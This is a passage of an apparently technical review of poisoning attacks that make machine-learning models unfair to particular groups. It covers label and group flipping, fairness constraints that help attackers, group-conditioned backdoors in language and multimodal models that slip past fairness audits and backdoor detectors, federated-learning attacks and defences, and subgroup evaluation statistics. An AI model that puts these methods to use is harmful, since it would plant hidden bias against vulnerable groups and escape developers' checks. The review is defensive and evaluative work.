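The attack widened the odds gap in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by between 15.9 and 83.4 points, and in four of them the gap reached its maximum of 100. It also worked on decision trees, where anchoring usually had little effect or narrowed the gap.

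These figures don't fit the claim that the attack is stealthy. Accuracy fell by between 4.4 and 41.9 points, and in eleven of the twelve cases by at least 18, which any developer would notice. The attack's aim makes such losses hard to avoid, because a model that predicted outcomes from group membership alone would be right for about 51 per cent of people in the COMPAS training data. For logistic regression, anchoring produced most of the same gap while reducing accuracy by less than half as much. Chan and Tong's attack still widened the gap more than anchoring did at most of the smaller amounts of poison they tested, but results from a doubled dataset are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do unnoticed.

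### Why fairness constraints can help the attacker

The models attacked in these studies were all trained without any protection for fairness. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that the obvious defence, a fairness constraint, can backfire. Under such a constraint, the learner chooses the most accurate model whose gap between groups on the training data stays below a limit.

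Suppose a training set has 1,000 people, and only 50 of them are minority members with a positive label. An attacker adds 100 unusual examples to this group. They make up about 9 per cent of the total loss if every example counts equally, so an ordinary learner can ignore them. But they are two-thirds of the group, and equalised odds compares the group's error rate with that of majority members who have the same label. If the model gets the poison wrong, the minority's measured error rate is very high. The learner can close the gap by fitting the poison, making more mistakes about the majority, or both, but each option makes the model perform worse on clean data.

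Chang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, with race as the group. They gave the attacker a separate pool of data from the same source. In the stronger attack, adversarial labelling, the attacker could add records from the pool with either the right or the wrong label. In the weaker one, adversarial sampling, the attacker could only choose which records to add, and each kept its recorded label. In both, the attacker chose records to lower overall accuracy, and the wider gaps were a side effect.

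The table shows the odds gap on clean test data, averaged over 100 runs, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The column headings give the largest gap allowed on the training data. The attack rows use the most damaging method for constrained models. For the unconstrained model, they use an earlier attack designed for such models.

| | No constraint | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
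| No poison | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random extra data | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random people, flipped labels | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial sampling | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial labelling | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The constraints worked on unpoisoned data, but under attack the strictest one produced the widest gap, about twice that of a model with no constraint. False labels added almost nothing to the damage, so checking every label wouldn't have stopped the attack.

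Other measurements support the explanation. The strongest attack put most of its poison into the smallest subgroup, Black people with the rarer label. The unconstrained models got nearly all the poison wrong, while models with a limit of 0.01 got about 20 per cent of it right, and almost 40 per cent when the attacker doubled the amount. With the doubled amount, the constrained models' accuracy approached that of always predicting the most common label. The minority lost more accuracy than the majority in the unconstrained models, but the majority lost more in the constrained ones.

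The experiment probably exaggerates the danger somewhat. Chang and colleagues took the hard cases, which an ordinary model gets badly wrong, out of the training and test data and put them in the attacker's pool. Real training data would already contain some of these cases. Still, random hard cases from the same pool did little damage, so most of the effect came from choosing them well. According to Jo, Sohn and Lee, whose own attack comes next, *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) later extended the method to several definitions of fairness.

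Any method that gives a small group extra weight, not just one that enforces equalised odds, also gives extra weight to poisoned data in that group. This is a concern for group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group.

### Changing the recorded group

A learner can only enforce fairness between the groups recorded in its data. Konstantinov and Lampert, whose theory appears below, point out that demographic data from surveys and online polls are often difficult and expensive to verify. An attacker can therefore change some people's recorded group while leaving every label correct.

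In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) worked out the minimum number of data changes that would make a learner return a target model chosen by the attacker. The learner has access to the whole data distribution and picks the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The attacker knows the learning procedure and can flip labels, recorded groups or both, but cannot change other features.

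Consider only people with a positive label. Let $r_0$ and $a_0$ be the shares of all records that belong to minority members whom the target model refuses and approves, and let $r_1$ and $a_1$ be the same for the majority. The attacker has to change at least this share of the data:

$$C=\frac{|r_0a_1-a_0r_1|}{\max\{r_0+r_1,\;a_0+a_1\}}.$$

The numerator is zero when the target model already approves both groups at the same rate. An attacker whose target is the single most accurate unconstrained model cancels the constraint. Jo and colleagues proved that $C$ is exactly the minimum for this target (strictly, the attacker can get as close to it as they like).

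Suppose the lender's records are now clean and the most accurate model approves 540 of the 600 majority borrowers who repaid, but only 70 of the 100 minority ones. Then $r_0=0.03$, $a_0=0.07$, $r_1=0.06$ and $a_1=0.54$, which gives

$$C=\frac{0.0162-0.0042}{0.61}\approx0.02,$$

or about 20 of the 1,000 records. The attacker takes 20 minority borrowers whom the model refuses and records them as majority. The minority's approval rate now appears to be 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent, and the majority's 540 out of 620, or 87.1 per cent. No labels have changed, so this is still the most accurate model, and it now appears to satisfy the constraint. Flipping the repayment labels of refused minority borrowers would take slightly more changes, about 22.

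The calculation assumes an attacker with complete knowledge, so a real attacker would probably need to change more records. But it shows that protecting the labels isn't enough. Label flipping could not distort the demographic parity check in the earlier example, but that check also relies on the recorded groups.

### Limits that hold for every learner

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that in some cases no learning algorithm can solve the problem. In their model, each training example has probability $\varepsilon$ of falling under the attacker's control, and the attacker may replace those examples with anything. The attacker knows the algorithm, the data distribution and the remaining examples. The result covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, and applies to every way of enforcing them, including cleaning the data first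 or adjusting the decisions afterwards.

The main bound concerns the excess gap, the unfairness that remains beyond what the learner could have achieved with clean data. In the worst case the unavoidable excess is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the population, $P_0$. A simple count shows why. The attacker can put all the corrupted examples in the rarer group, where they make up a share of

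$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{P_0}\quad\text{when }\varepsilon\text{ is much smaller than }P_0.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the corrupted share of the rarer group's examples is about 2 per cent if that group is half the population, but about 17 per cent if it is a twentieth. The learner's estimate of the group's approval rate can be wrong by a similar amount. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of corrupted examples grows too.

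Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that an attacker can sometimes make any learner return a model with the best possible accuracy and a large fairness gap. A developer who monitors only accuracy would have no reason to suspect the attack. They gave two learning algorithms whose worst-case results match the limits up to a constant factor, so the limits are about as strong as they can be.

These are worst-case results about particular distributions and sets of allowed models. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) studies the same type of attacker and notes that this attacker can also represent unknown natural faults in the data. How much a fair learner loses depends partly on which models it may choose. Konstantinov and Lampert's learner must pick one fixed rule from a given list, which may contain no suitable rule.

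Under demographic parity, a learner can limit the loss of accuracy from poisoning if it can also make some decisions at random, at a different rate for each group. Suppose poison makes a good model's approval rate in the rarer group look wrong by $\varepsilon/P_0$. The learner can restore apparent parity by randomly changing about that share of its decisions in the rarer group. This affects about $P_0\times\varepsilon/P_0=\varepsilon$ of the whole population, so overall accuracy falls by at most roughly $\varepsilon$, the share of corrupted data. Accuracy can fall further under equal opportunity, because approving more qualified people may mean approving many unqualified people whose data look the same.

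The reply preserves accuracy but does not protect people in the rarer group. All the random changes affect that group, and in the example where it makes up a twentieth of the population, they would alter roughly one in six of the decisions about its members. The real fairness gap may still be of order $\varepsilon/P_0$.

Chang and colleagues describe a proof by Blum and Stangl that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best model from data with uniformly random label errors or missing people in one group. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate classifier for each group. The same constraint may therefore help when labelling is careless but do harm when an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt.

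### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested a simple attack on a neural network that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained the network, DenseNet121, using a public collection of 26,684 images. The attacker picks one demographic group and flips some of its labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". The attack uses no optimisation and, unlike a backdoor conditioned on a group, no trigger.

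The study covered 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of the two. For each group, Kulkarni and colleagues flipped 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the positive labels and trained five models on different splits of the data. They then used correctly labelled test images to measure the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classified as healthy.

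Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group. When half of their positive labels were flipped, the model's miss rate for pneumonia was still 4 percentage points lower for them than for all patients. When three-quarters were flipped, it was 5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group's own miss rate rose between no flipping and three-quarters flipped, and that rise was significant. The study doesn't estimate how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose.

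The attacker therefore had to corrupt most of the positive labels for under-20s to push the group's miss rate above average. But under-20s supplied only about 1,070 of the 18,500 training images, so flipping every positive label in the group would change less than 6 per cent of the training labels.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of how well medical classifiers perform, didn't reveal the damage. It is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. For under-20s and for women, it didn't change significantly between no flipping and 75 per cent flipping, although the miss rate rose. The poison probably lowered the scores of everyone in the group by similar amounts, so their order stayed the same but more of the sick patients fell below the threshold for a positive result. The attacker also corrupted the validation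 data, so a developer who compared miss rates by group on those images could have been misled, like the lender in the earlier example.

Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable because they found no significant effect on overall performance. This is convincing for a small group but less so for women, whose images made up 41 per cent of the test set. If pneumonia is equally common in both sexes, a 10-point rise in women's miss rate would raise the overall miss rate by about 4 points if men's stayed the same. Five training runs may be too few to detect a change of that size reliably.

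The study compares groups using a score $\nu$, the slope of a logistic curve that relates the amount of flipping to the difference between a group's miss rate and the overall rate. A higher score is supposed to mean greater vulnerability. With DenseNet121, the score was 3.85 for under-20s and 0.94 for people aged 40 to 60, and these were also the highest- and lowest-scoring age groups with two other network designs. Women scored higher than men with DenseNet121 (3.91 against 3.59) but lower with the other two.

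Another reason to interpret $\nu$ with care is that it seems to reflect mostly which group does worse than average, and hardly by how much. When the attacker targeted women, it was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried two alternative scores, and on both, smaller groups were much more vulnerable (rank correlations between score and group size of −0.87 and −0.89). They preferred $\nu$ because it also identified other groups that an attack affected, but its correlation with group size was 0.34 and not significant. Because the result depends on the score, the study can't settle whether small patient groups are at greater risk.

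The damage often spread to similar patients. Flipping labels for men aged 60 to 80 also affected men aged 40 to 60. When the attacker targeted females under 20, the score was −0.18 for that group but 1.99 for males under 20, so the attack mainly affected a group it wasn't aimed at. The network apparently detected youth more readily than the combination of youth and sex.

Some of the bias carried over to X-rays from other hospitals. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 had a score of 2.54 on the original test images and 2.45 and 2.41 on two large external collections. The attack on under-20s seemed to disappear there, but those collections contain no children, and under-20s make up less than 1 per cent of the images. A hospital that checked the model on them would have learned almost nothing about how well it worked for under-20s.

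## Attacks on the model itself and on shared training

A developer with enough correctly labelled test data from the right subgroup could detect any of the subgroup attacks described so far, because they cause extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. An attacker can avoid this by using a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour on the subgroup normal until a trigger appears. Attackers have more options when they control the model or take part in training. Someone who publishes a model can shape its internal representation directly, and a participant in shared training can send the others a harmful update. Compromised training software can relabel a chosen subgroup while the model trains.

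### Backdoors that harm one group

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, built a backdoor that works mainly on inputs from a single group, whereas an ordinary backdoor works on inputs from any group. Their main example is a filter for toxic comments. If someone adds a few trigger words to an abusive comment about Jewish people, the filter classifies it as harmless. The same words have much less effect on abuse about other groups, and without them the filter works as usual.

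Let $G$ be the attacked group and $G'$ everyone else. Write $x\oplus\tau$ for an input with the trigger added, $y$ for its correct label and $y^*$ for the label the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make the trained model's value of this sum small:

$$\sum_{G\cup G'}\ell(x,y)\;+\;\sum_{G'}\ell(x\oplus\tau,\,y)\;+\;\sum_{G}\ell(x\oplus\tau,\,y^{*}).$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The second makes it ignore the trigger outside the attacked group, and the third makes it give the wrong label when the trigger appears inside the group.

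The attacker in *BadFair* does this through the training data alone, without access to the model. They add the trigger to some examples from every group but change the labels only in the attacked group. The correctly labelled examples are needed to confine the attack to that group. When Xue and colleagues left them out, the trigger worked on 97.6 per cent of inputs from the attacked group and 97.4 per cent of the others, because the model had learned to respond to the trigger and ignore the group. Including them changed these figures to 79.5 and 24.4 per cent. Choosing better trigger words with the help of a substitute model then raised success in the attacked group to 91.1 per cent and lowered it elsewhere to 21.8 per cent. Al Mamun and colleagues also used contrasting examples from other groups, pairing refusals about one group with helpful answers about others.

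The full attack also worked on two other tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, where it targeted women, and the topic of news stories, where it targeted stories about Asia. Across the three tasks and three language models, it succeeded on an average of about 90 per cent of triggered inputs from the attacked group and 20 per cent of other triggered inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only about one percentage point.

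These results required a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments, 15 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger (about 27,000 comments for the toxicity filter). When 1 per cent did (about 1,800 comments), the attack still succeeded on 82.2 per cent of the attacked group, but also on 42.3 per cent of the others.

The attacker must also be able to put the trigger into the input. The author of an abusive comment can do this easily, but an attacker who wants a hospital to misdiagnose someone would have to alter that patient's scan. A backdoor is therefore harder to find than flipped labels but may harm fewer people.

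### Why a fairness audit misses the backdoor

A fairness audit usually runs the model on test data and computes one or more fairness gaps, which depend only on the model's decisions about that data. If no test input contains the trigger, a backdoored model can pass because it makes nearly the same decisions as a clean one. The table gives Xue and colleagues' audit results for the toxicity filter, with the gaps in percentage points. The last row gives the results for their version of Jagielski and colleagues' label-flipping attack.

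| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 14.3 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Backdoored | 88.4% | 18.5 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Label flipping | 71.2% | 35.2 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The backdoor widened the parity gap by about 4 points. A developer with a clean model for comparison might notice that, but a developer who trained only on the poisoned data wouldn't have a clean model. When the trigger was present, the accuracy gap was 45.5 points.

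Tools designed to find backdoors also performed poorly. They search for a pattern that moves inputs from one class to another, and they test it on a mixture of inputs from all groups, so a trigger that works on only one group looks weak. In a test with 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, two such tools classified 94 to 99 per cent of the models correctly when the backdoors were ordinary, but only 54 and 58 per cent when the backdoor was group-conditioned. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Searching for a trigger separately in each group raised accuracy to 70 per cent in a smaller test of 20 models, but the defender has to know which groups to search.

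### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Many organisations download a public model and train it further on their own data, which tends to overwrite some of what the model learned earlier, including backdoors. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) studied whether a group-conditioned backdoor could survive this further training in multimodal models, which take both images and text. The attacker trains the model before releasing it, and so has much more control than the attacker in *BadFair*.

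The attacker uses this control to shape the model's inner layers. If women are the attacked group, the attacker trains the model so that the trigger barely changes its representations of men's images but moves those of women's images away from the originals and into one tight cluster. That cluster should shift as a unit during later training. The attacker also simulates this later training by repeatedly training the model on clean data from similar tasks and then adjusting the trigger until it works again.

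The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women on triggered images, in percentage points. The attack targeted women in photographs of skin lesions and men in chest X-rays. The ranges cover three methods of updating the model. The simpler backdoor is an adapted version of *BadFair*.

| Backdoor | Skin, at release | Skin, after two updates | Chest, at release | Chest, after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
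| Designed to persist | 49.2 | 27.6–33.0 | 22.7 | 13.7–15.3 |
| Simpler | 55.7 | 5.9–7.3 | 32.1 | 1.6–3.6 |

Further training therefore removed most of the simpler backdoor but left more than half of the gap caused by the persistent one. After two updates with one of the methods, the skin model correctly classified about 93 per cent of triggered images of men and 62 per cent of triggered images of women. The chest results matter less in practice, because the chest model classified only about a third of clean X-rays correctly at release and just over half after the updates.

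Two details cast some doubt on how well the backdoor persists. Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10 per cent of the training data "at each stage", which is hard to reconcile with a victim who updates the model on clean data. If the later stages did contain poison, the results would overstate persistence, and this could also explain why the gap in another model, DeepSeek-VL, grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after two updates. The final gap for the skin model is also inconsistent: it is 28 to 33 points in the main results but 58 to 69 in a later comparison using the same model, dataset and update methods.

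The backdoor was also much weaker on skin photographs from a different population of patients, where the gap was about 5 to 12 points. The trigger could change each pixel by up to 48 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would probably notice.

At release, the skin model was about 8 points more accurate for women than for men on clean images. An auditor might therefore have concluded that it disadvantaged men, although the backdoor harms women. The two simpler backdoors that Luo and Shu tested produced similar gaps, so this gap may have come from the data and not from the new attack. After two updates, the gap was at most 1.5 points.

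Standard defences helped only partly. Pruning, which removes some of the network's units, reduced the triggered gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points in one test. Spectral signatures, a method of screening training data that is covered later, did not reduce it.

### Label flipping in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the participants, called clients, train the server's current model on their own data. Client $k$ returns an update $\Delta_k$, the change in the model's parameters, and the server combines the updates:

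$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\sum_k\omega_k\Delta_k,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the weight $\omega_k$ is usually the client's share of all the training data. The server never sees the data, so it can't check the labels.

In the simplest attack, source-to-target label flipping, malicious clients relabel all their examples of one class (the source) as another (the target) and then train normally. If enough clients do this, the shared model starts making the same mistake for everyone.

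In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack with 50 clients whose data differed considerably. In the worst case, a quarter of the clients were malicious and the task was to classify network traffic. With any of four existing defences, the model recognised less than 0.3 per cent of the source class but still worked fairly well on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.70 and 0.73 out of 1.

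GShield compares the directions of the clients' updates, using only the last layer of the network. It assumes that no one attacks during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of these rounds it divides the clients into two clusters according to how similar their updates are, keeps the larger cluster, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its similarity scores. After that it accepts a client with score $s_k$ only if

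$$\frac{|s_k-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed threshold. In the worst case above, the model protected by GShield recognised 76.8 per cent of the source class.

The abstract claims an improvement of 43 to 65 per cent on the attacked class. This range matches GShield's lead, in percentage points, over four rival defences in a single setting, where 5 per cent of clients were malicious. Unusually, all four rivals did better when that share doubled, which suggests that chance played a large part. With 10 per cent malicious clients, GShield's lead over the best rival was about 8 points. On photographs of clothing with 5 per cent malicious clients, it was only 0.4 points.

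### Mistaking honest clients for attackers

Honest clients can send unusual updates too. A children's hospital has different patients from a general hospital, so its update may look suspicious even if every label is correct. GShield excludes some honest clients by design. In its opening rounds, when all clients are supposed to be honest, it still divides them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Sameera and colleagues describe the discarded updates as outliers or low quality. They evaluate the defence mainly by F1 score and by how much of the source class the model recognises, neither of which measures how many honest clients the server ignored.

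Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, avoid comparing updates. Each client tests the shared model on their own labelled data and reports its accuracy, $a_k$. A client with many flipped labels will report low accuracy, because a model trained mostly on correct labels disagrees with the false ones. Every client starts with the same trust score $t_k$, and in each round the server changes it by

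$$\pm\,0.1\,(\bar a-a_k)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average accuracy. The change is negative for clients below the average and positive for the rest. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to one and uses them as weights. It permanently excludes a client whose score has fallen below 0.0005 in six rounds.

When 40 per cent of clients were malicious, this defence kept the model's accuracy on handwritten digits at an average of 97.1 per cent over the training rounds, compared with 51.9 per cent for plain averaging. The best rival defences reached 97.5 per cent but needed 5 to 50 times as much computing time on the server. However, the attack was easy to detect because the malicious clients swapped labels in all ten classes.

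An attack on a small subgroup would be much harder to detect. If we assume 100 clients and ignore the rescaling, each client starts with a trust score of 0.01. A client who flips every label might report accuracy 60 points below the average and lose $0.1\times0.6^2=0.036$ in one round, which is more than their whole score. A client who flips only the labels of a subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of their data reports accuracy about 2 points below the average and loses 0.00004 per round. Their score would take almost 240 rounds to reach the threshold, longer than the 200 rounds of the digit experiments.

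An honest clinic whose patients belong to a group the model serves badly might report accuracy 20 points below the average. It would lose 0.004 per round, and if the difference lasted, the server would exclude it in round eight. The defence would then keep the client attacking the subgroup and remove the clinic, which may have been one of the few sources of correct labels for that group. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can remove honest clients whose data remain unusual. They also assume that protected software calculates the accuracy, since a client could otherwise avoid the penalty by reporting a false figure.

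### Updates designed to make a model unfair

A client who controls their own training can bias the model without using wrong labels. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called EAB-FL, which looks for parameters that contribute little to accuracy and uses them to introduce bias. The paper also cites an attack in which one malicious client increased the parity gap by up to 90 per cent. Defences that look for a loss of accuracy are likely to miss such attacks.

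*Fairis* gives less weight to clients whose models are less fair. Each client reports $F_k$, the equal opportunity gap of their own model on their own data, as a number between 0 and 1. The server then uses the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)},\qquad \eta>1.$$

With $\eta=1.01$, three lenders with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 get about 47, 42 and 11 per cent of the weight. An attacker could make up for a low weight by sending a very large update, so the server also shrinks any update above a set size. Together, these rules limit how far one client can move the shared model, and the limit tightens as the client's reported gap grows.

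Trivedi and colleagues tested the method with three clients, one of them malicious. On data about credit card customers in Taiwan, an attacker whose accuracy stayed within 4 points of normal got 15 to 27 per cent of the weight instead of a third. On the Adult census data, the attacker got slightly more than a third at all but the strongest level of attack. The honest clients' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked better than average, which shows that existing bias can hide bias added deliberately.

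Reducing the attacker's weight also did not necessarily protect the honest clients. On the Taiwanese data, the strongest attack left the attacker with only 5 per cent of the weight, but the honest clients' equal opportunity gap was between 41 and 54 points under every method tested.

*Fairis* reduces the weight of an honest lender with a wide gap just as it does an attacker's, although it never excludes a client completely. The gap may be wide only by chance if the lender has few customers from one group. A small local gap can also be misleading. If one lender serves mostly men and approves all its creditworthy applicants, while another serves mostly women and rejects all its creditworthy applicants, each has a gap of zero, but the gap across both lenders is close to its maximum. The method also depends on honest reporting, since a client who can send a false $F_k$ can avoid the penalty.

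### Steering recommendations for one group of users

An attacker may want to influence a subgroup without causing mistakes. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied federated recommender systems, in which each user's device keeps a private profile and helps train a shared model of the items. The attacker wants the system to recommend a product, such as a health supplement, to older people and hardly anyone else.

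The attacker doesn't know any user's age, so they identify the group by items its members are likely to have chosen, such as medicines and walking sticks. They create one set of artificial profiles for users who chose these items and another for users who chose random items. Then they send updates that move the promoted product closer to the first set of profiles and further from the second.

When 0.1 per cent of users in a film dataset were malicious, or about 6 among 6,040, the promoted item appeared in the top five recommendations of every targeted user and 3.8 per cent of the others. The quality of the recommendations hardly changed. The attack was less selective on a dataset of computer games, where the item reached the top ten of every targeted user and 57.7 per cent of the others.

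These tests targeted people who had chosen the same few films or games, not people of a certain age. Some of the groups were tiny. The percentages for a smaller film dataset suggest that only about seven users were eligible to receive the promoted item. The results show that an attacker can reach people with a distinctive set of choices, but a broad group such as older people would probably be harder to separate from everyone else.

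Using the median of the updates instead of their average weakened the attack when very few users were malicious, especially on the film data. But Yan and colleagues report that this defence stopped working once 1 per cent of users were malicious, and it made recommendations worse for everyone. The median also discards most of the information from honest users with unusual tastes.

### Exploiting a bias the model already has

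If a deployed model already misses more cases in one subgroup, anyone who discovers this can exploit it without changing the model or its data. They might find the weakness by trying different inputs or by reading a published audit.

Suppose a fraud detector misses 5 per cent of fraudulent applications made in the names of city residents and 20 per cent of those made in the names of rural residents. If 95 per cent of attempts use city addresses, the detector misses 5.75 per cent overall. A fraudster who uses only rural addresses succeeds 20 per cent of the time, about three and a half times the rate the developer expected. The same can happen with a toxicity filter. Even the clean filter in Xue and colleagues' experiments had an equal opportunity gap of 7.4 points between comments about different groups.

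Checking labels, searching for triggers and filtering updates can't stop this kind of attack, because there is no corruption to find. The developer has to reduce the difference between the groups or compensate for it, for example by having people review more cases from the weaker group. But extra review means delays and more intrusive checks for honest members of that group, who may already get worse service from the model.

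## Measuring worst-subgroup performance and the cost of failures

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on all test cases together, which gives a subgroup only as much influence as its size. If $\gamma$ is the subgroup's share of the cases, an attack lowers overall accuracy by

$$\gamma\times\text{Target}+(1-\gamma)\times\text{Collateral}.$$

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy on 1 per cent of cases from 90 to 40 per cent, with collateral damage of 0.5 percentage points on the other cases. Overall accuracy falls by $0.01\times50+0.99\times0.5\approx1$ point. The subgroup has lost more than half its correct answers, yet half of the overall drop comes from small losses elsewhere. On a test set of 1,000 cases, chance alone can move a measured accuracy of 90 per cent by almost 2 points in either direction. Most developers also have no clean model to compare with, so they wouldn't know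 that accuracy had fallen.

### Losing 3 per cent of the data

*Poisoned Acoustics* reports an attack that left a model's overall accuracy unchanged at 87.6 per cent. The study used about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne, of which 84.4 per cent were of cars and 2.7 per cent were of trucks. After the attacker flipped 48 labels (0.5 per cent of the total), the model classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs.

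The paper argues that attacks on rare classes are bound to escape notice, because the failure of a whole class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. But by the formula above, this limit holds for a complete failure only if there is no collateral damage. A model that learns to classify truck sounds as cars might start to classify bus sounds as cars too, and those mistakes would lower overall accuracy further.

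Even without collateral damage, losing a 3 per cent class should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points if the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks. Accuracy didn't fall at all, so either the clean model recognised few trucks or the poisoned model improved on something else, perhaps because it stopped mistaking cars for trucks. The paper doesn't report the clean model's accuracy on trucks, only that it classified about 0 per cent of them as cars, which would also be true of a model that classified them all as buses.

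A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4 per cent, 3.2 points less than the clean model, so the clean model may well have been poor on every rare class. The attack clearly changed how the model classified trucks, but the damage to the target could be anything from almost none to near-total.

The paper recommends checking accuracy by class, which would have revealed the change. This is easy for trucks because "truck" is one of the labels, but checking accuracy for older women or for emails in Portuguese requires a separate record of which test cases belong to the group.

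### Scores for the worst group

Suppose the developer has such a record for $K$ groups, with accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_K$, and overall accuracy $a$. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the $K$ values. Two related measures are the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy and the average over the $m$ worst groups:

$$a_{\min}=\min_k a_k,\qquad a-a_{\min},\qquad \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_{(j)},$$

where $a_{(1)}$ is the lowest accuracy, $a_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on.

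These measures can reveal serious failures even when nobody has attacked the model. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained a network to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Its accuracy was 95.7 per cent overall but 40.3 per cent on its worst subgroup, blond men, who made up 6 per cent of the blond faces. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of poisoning.

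Worst-group accuracy can also miss an attack. If a model scores 65 per cent on one group, an attacker can lower its accuracy on another from 95 to 70 per cent without changing the lowest score. Averaging over several groups, as Jagielski and colleagues did for the five worst-hit clusters, gives a steadier figure but understates the damage to any one group. A 50-point fall in a single group lowers a five-group average by at most 10 points. A developer looking for an attack should therefore compare each group's score with its score under an earlier, trusted model.

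Accuracy isn't always the best score for comparing groups, because it depends on how common the condition is in each group. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a skin cancer classifier using *meval*, a set of statistical tools for evaluating models by subgroup. The classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently mainly because cancer was more common in some of them. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is, did not differ significantly.

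The area under the curve has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the threshold at which the model turns scores into decisions. Sutariya and Petersen found that a chest X-ray model had a significant racial gap in how often it wrongly declared patients free of disease, but no significant gap in the area under the curve. Kulkarni and colleagues' attack on pneumonia detection also raised miss rates without significantly changing that area. To detect this harm, a developer has to measure missed cases and false alarms separately, at the threshold the deployed model will use.

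A group's score may also be low because its members' cases are harder. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to match the group's mix of cases. Any remaining gap must have some other cause. But this method may hide a subgroup attack. Poisoning also affects similar cases, so the people who best match the attacked group may have suffered some of the same damage.

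### How chance produces a bad worst group

Scores for small groups are unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is 90 per cent, and the developer has 40 test cases. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{40}}\approx0.047,$$

so about 95 per cent of the time the score will be within roughly 9 points of the true figure. If the developer tests 100 such groups, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the lowest score will be about 77 per cent on average and the highest about 99. The model would appear to have a gap of more than 20 points between its best and worst groups when there is no gap at all.

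More test data reduces the problem, but measuring an accuracy of 90 per cent to within 3 points takes about 384 cases. If the subgroup is 1 per cent of the population, a random sample would need about 38,400 labelled cases to contain that many, so it is usually cheaper to seek out members of the subgroup and label their cases. Many test sets are far too small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examined groups in one set of diabetes data, and almost half of them had fewer than 25 cases.

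Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of the differences between groups tend to be too high for this reason. For one summary, the variance of the scores across groups, they could calculate the excess exactly. If $Y_k$ is the measured score of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true score and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then

$$\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(Y)]=\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

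The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example of 100 equally good groups, the measured variance would be about 0.00225 on average, all of it from sampling error.

The correction needs another step if the developer also wants an interval showing how uncertain the result is. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement and recalculates the variance each time. Each resample adds sampling error to the error already in the test data, roughly doubling the total, so Lum and colleagues subtract both parts.

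They tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups of 50 cases and a true accuracy of 80 per cent in every group. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true variance, which is zero here, in about 950 of the datasets. The uncorrected and single-corrected intervals never contained it, while the double-corrected intervals contained it in 99.7 per cent of datasets. On the Adult census data, a model's ability to identify high earners appeared to differ by race and age when the intervals were uncorrected. After the double correction, the data were consistent with no difference.

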